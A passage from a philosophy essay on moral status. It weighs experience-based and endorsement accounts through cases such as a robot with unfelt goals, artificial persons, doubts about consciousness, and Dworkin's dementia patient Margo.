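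No experience-based account gives the robot any standing. An endorsement account can give it standing if unfelt goals are attitudes that an informed version of the robot could inherit. In support, Ladak cites Erica Neely's example of someone who steps on the foot of a person who can't feel pain. If the person doesn't want her foot stepped on, this seems to harm her even though it doesn't hurt. The example is not decisive, because she can still feel annoyed. Ladak also cites Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, who think that a right not to suffer pain requires sentience, but that a right to freedom may require only goals and the ability to choose rationally.

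If goals are simply patterns of behaviour, a navigation app has goals, because it recalculates the route whenever the driver misses a turn. One could then say that an informed version of the app would object to missed turns. Veit and Browning point out that simple machines evaluate things and that nobody supposes this matters morally. They add that people who think unconscious evaluations do matter have not yet offered a good argument for it.

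The robot also needs an informed version less than Ada does. Sobel justified idealisation as a way to give people an accurate understanding of what their options would be like to experience, and the robot experiences nothing. We can tell it that a bridge on its route has collapsed, but not what measles feels like. If we made its informed version conscious so that it could understand this, its objections might come from the consciousness we had added. So the endorsement theorist can include the robot only by holding that unfelt goals matter, and then it seems to be the goals that make the robot count.

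Delon accepts this conclusion in *Agential value*, where he holds that either sentience or agency is enough for moral status. He argues that things can be good or bad for an agent because they promote its aims, or because they involve planning, exploring or playing, whether or not the agent feels anything. An endorsement theorist could therefore say that the robot has interests that its informed version could defend. But Delon's account doesn't support the claim that the informed version's verdict grounds the robot's moral status, because it treats the robot's actual agency as enough.

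Levy (2020) similarly argues, in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, that animals' moral standing can rest largely on mental states that may not be conscious. An endorsement theorist could use this to construct an informed version of a bee without first knowing whether bees feel anything, but she would still have to say which of the bee's states count as objections.

### Persons without feelings

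Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a conclusion like Delon's from political philosophy. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls counted citizens as free and equal persons because they have two "moral powers":

- *A sense of justice* is, roughly, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and to act on them because they are fair.
- *A conception of the good* is a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. The moral power is the capacity to form such a view, revise it and rationally pursue it.

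Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think any current system has both powers, or that the powers will appear unless developers deliberately build them in. They also think that treating an artificial person as merely sentient would seriously wrong it, because we owe persons more than managing their feelings.

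One could avoid this conclusion by adding sentience to Rawls's list. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject this because Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite their disagreements about religion and metaphysics, and few topics are more disputed than consciousness. They would accept artificial persons but not give them exactly the same rights as human beings, because the two might need different things to survive or have different motives for cooperating.

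Their argument helps an endorsement theorist in one way. Rawls calls persons "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning that their claims carry weight because they are the ones making them. If that is right, an objection can have authority even if the being that makes it has never felt anything. But the being must actually have the two powers. A hen has neither, and giving them to its informed version wouldn't make the hen a person. An artificial person could make its own claims, so it wouldn't need an informed version to make them on its behalf.

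Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are also asking who should be an equal member of a political society, which is a narrower question than who counts at all. They don't deny that an animal's suffering could matter. Even if a being with the two powers counts without sentience, Iris might still count only because of her pain.

### Doubts about consciousness

The philosopher François Kammerer attacks sentientism more directly, by arguing that consciousness probably has no special moral importance. Dung sets out two of his arguments. One concerns cases in which there may be no fact about whether a being is conscious:

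1. For many kinds of being, there is no fact of the matter about whether they are sentient.
2. If moral status depends only on sentience, then there is no fact of the matter about whether those beings have moral status.
3. But with rare exceptions, there is a fact about whether a being has moral status.
4. So moral status doesn't depend only on sentience.

According to Kammerer, the first premise follows from a materialist view of the mind. Suppose human consciousness consists in broadcasting information widely around the brain. A rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical. If consciousness is just the physical process, there may be no further fact that settles whether the rabbit's version is similar enough to count as conscious.

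Kammerer's other argument is about our evidence that pain is bad. People are sure of this because pain seems obviously bad when they feel it. But when we introspect, consciousness also seems not to be a physical process. If materialism is true, that impression is false, and Kammerer thinks this should make us less confident that pain is bad.

Dung replies that materialists have to accept only modest indeterminacy, which is compatible with sentience helping to determine moral status. He also denies that materialism gives us a reason to distrust introspection about whether consciousness matters. He claims only that consciousness matters in some cases, and he allows that other things may matter too. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Kammerer maintains that the problem remains.

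Veit and Browning defend sentientism against a related argument from illusionism, the view that consciousness doesn't have the special properties that many philosophers attribute to it. They hold a view close to illusionism themselves and see no conflict with sentientism. On their reading, illusionists such as Daniel Dennett deny only that suffering is what philosophers have taken it to be, not that people suffer.

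If Kammerer is right, the endorsement account loses its main rival, and Dung notes that opponents of sentientism often suggest strong preferences as a replacement. But both of Kammerer's arguments also threaten the endorsement account. If it is unclear whether a snail is conscious, it is probably also unclear whether it has preferences, and which of its many possible informed versions to consult. And if introspection is a poor guide to what makes pain bad, more vivid knowledge of pain may not make Ada+ a better judge, since she learns that measles is worse than a needle largely by knowing how each feels.

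Dung's modest view is easier for an endorsement theorist to accept than Veit and Browning's sentientism, because if consciousness is only one of the things that matter, a being's objections could matter too. Veit and Browning allow those objections to matter only when the being is conscious, so their view excludes Kagan's robots but can include Helen.

### Margo

The hardest cases for both accounts involve people who have changed. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student visited. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed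 Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

On an experience-based account, Margo should get the antibiotics, because her life is pleasant and likely to remain so for a while. Dworkin thought she should not. He distinguished *experiential interests*, which are interests in enjoying things, from *critical interests*, which depend on a person's judgement of what makes her life a good one. He believed that patients at Margo's stage have only experiential interests left, but that the critical interests they once had still count, and count for more. He thought years of dementia could spoil a life for someone who had cared about its overall character, as a bad last scene can spoil a play. He therefore concluded that letting Margo die would be *better for her*, as well as what she had asked for.

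In a 1995 reply, Rebecca Dresser doubted that healthy people know enough about living with dementia to make such decisions well. She also pointed out that many people take life a day at a time and don't try to shape it as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska objected in 1999 that many patients at this stage can still *value* things. A woman who can't remember what year it is may care deeply about being kind to her visitors, and not just enjoy their company. If so, she still has critical interests of her own.

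Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, goes further than either of them by denying that her patient's past desires have any bearing on what is good for her now. The patient, Rupina, is like Margo but is also afraid of dying, and she understood when she signed her document that people with dementia can be happy. Jaworska's objection turns Rupina's case into a conflict between past and present values, and Dworkin could still say the past values win.

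She compares Rupina with Fariya, who spent years longing to publish her poems and then gave up poetry to become a critic. Fariya is now glad that the poems never came out, because the critics she admires don't take poets seriously. Someone who published them now would harm her, and we conclude this without giving the younger Fariya's wishes any weight. Treating the earlier Rupina as a separate person with interests of her own doesn't help either. If a charity could give the same benefit to a dead stranger or a living one, hardly anyone would think their claims were equal.

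Hawkins concludes that antibiotics would be best for Rupina. She leaves open whether respect for Rupina's autonomy requires doctors to follow the document anyway.

An endorsement theorist has to decide which informed Margo to ask. If we correct Margo's confusion and restore her memory, we get the woman who signed the document, and she refuses the antibiotics. If we only explain to the present Margo, in words she can follow, that the pills will stop her dying of a chest infection, she will presumably want them. Restoring the ability to reason seemed harmless when the patient was a frightened child, but here it also restores values that the patient no longer holds.

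We could ask the restored Margo what she wants for a woman in Margo's condition, who enjoys her sandwiches and her books. She might relent, or she might say that it is still her life and she does not want it to end this way. We let the informed version of the Christian Scientist object to a transfusion on grounds other than her welfare, so it would be arbitrary not to let the restored Margo object on such grounds too.

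The rule that seemed to work for Nora, that S+ should use the values S had before the treatment, favours giving Margo the antibiotics. The treatment here is leaving her to die of pneumonia, and her values just before it are her present ones. The reason for using Nora's earlier values doesn't apply to Margo, even though Margo's present contentment came from a disease, just as Nora's came from a pill. We used Nora's earlier values in order to judge the brother who drugged her, but nobody gave Margo dementia. Protecting Margo's old values would also mean taking away what she has left.

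I agree with Hawkins about the antibiotics. The experience-based account gives the right answer in this case, but it doesn't easily explain why the document should trouble anyone. Suppose Margo was a vegetarian for forty years, and her nursing home starts serving her ham, which she loves. Her daughter may feel that the staff are wronging her mother, even though lunch is now the best part of her mother's day. The daughter may be mistaken, but her worry is understandable, and it concerns something other than how Margo feels.

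### Who counts and how we may treat them

The modest endorsement account becomes a mixed view if we keep the treatment part of the endorsement test but replace the status part with the claim that S is morally considerable if and only if S is capable of the right kind of experience. Chalmers suggests something similar when he speculates that consciousness *enables* other things to have value. Friendship and the satisfaction of desires may be worth more than any feeling they produce, but on his view they have value only for conscious beings, because nothing is meaningful to a being without consciousness.

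This gives plausible answers in most of the cases above. Iris counts because she feels pain, Helen's husband wrongs her although she never feels anything amiss, and the navigation app can't be wronged. Vera's status depends on what "the right kind of experience" is. If it must be pleasant or unpleasant, she doesn't count, and what she would say about her beetles doesn't matter. If any experience will do, the blob counts too, though its informed version would have nothing to object to. Requiring conscious attitudes would include Vera and exclude the blob.

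Smithies raises a difficulty for views like this. If lies can wrong Helen without affecting her experience, it is not obvious why she has to be conscious for them to wrong her. A zombie in her place would have the same marriage and the same dishonest husband. Chalmers says that value requires consciousness, but Smithies thinks this only restates what we wanted to explain.

His own answer is that a person's desires involve dispositions to feel. Helen wants a faithful husband, and part of wanting this is being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of having one. The lie thwarts something she cares about in this way, even though she never finds out. A zombie can't care about anything in this way, so the same lie would thwart nothing it cares about in this way. This explains Helen's case well, and a mixed view could adopt it, but only by leaving out Vera. Someone who wants to include Vera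 could say instead that caring requires conscious judgement, though it is less clear why judgement must be conscious to matter.

The mixed view also needs to cover cases where S+ doesn't object to S's suffering. Two earlier examples were the hen whose informed version is saintly enough to forgive the farmer, and the servant whose designer made it suffer gladly. If S+'s objections are the only measure of how we may treat a being that counts, neither of them has much of a complaint. It would be strange to include the hen because she can suffer and then ignore her suffering because her informed version forgives it.

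It seems better to let experience keep giving us reasons after it has settled who counts. Suppose Paul has a weak heart, and his surgeon explains that the memory drug is slightly safer for him than an anaesthetic. He understands exactly what the hour will be like and chooses the memory drug, and his informed version agrees. The surgeon doesn't wrong him by going ahead. But if a colleague comes in halfway through with an anaesthetic that is as safe as the memory drug, the surgeon should use it at once, because Paul accepted the pain only to protect his heart and it hurts as much as it would have without his agreement.
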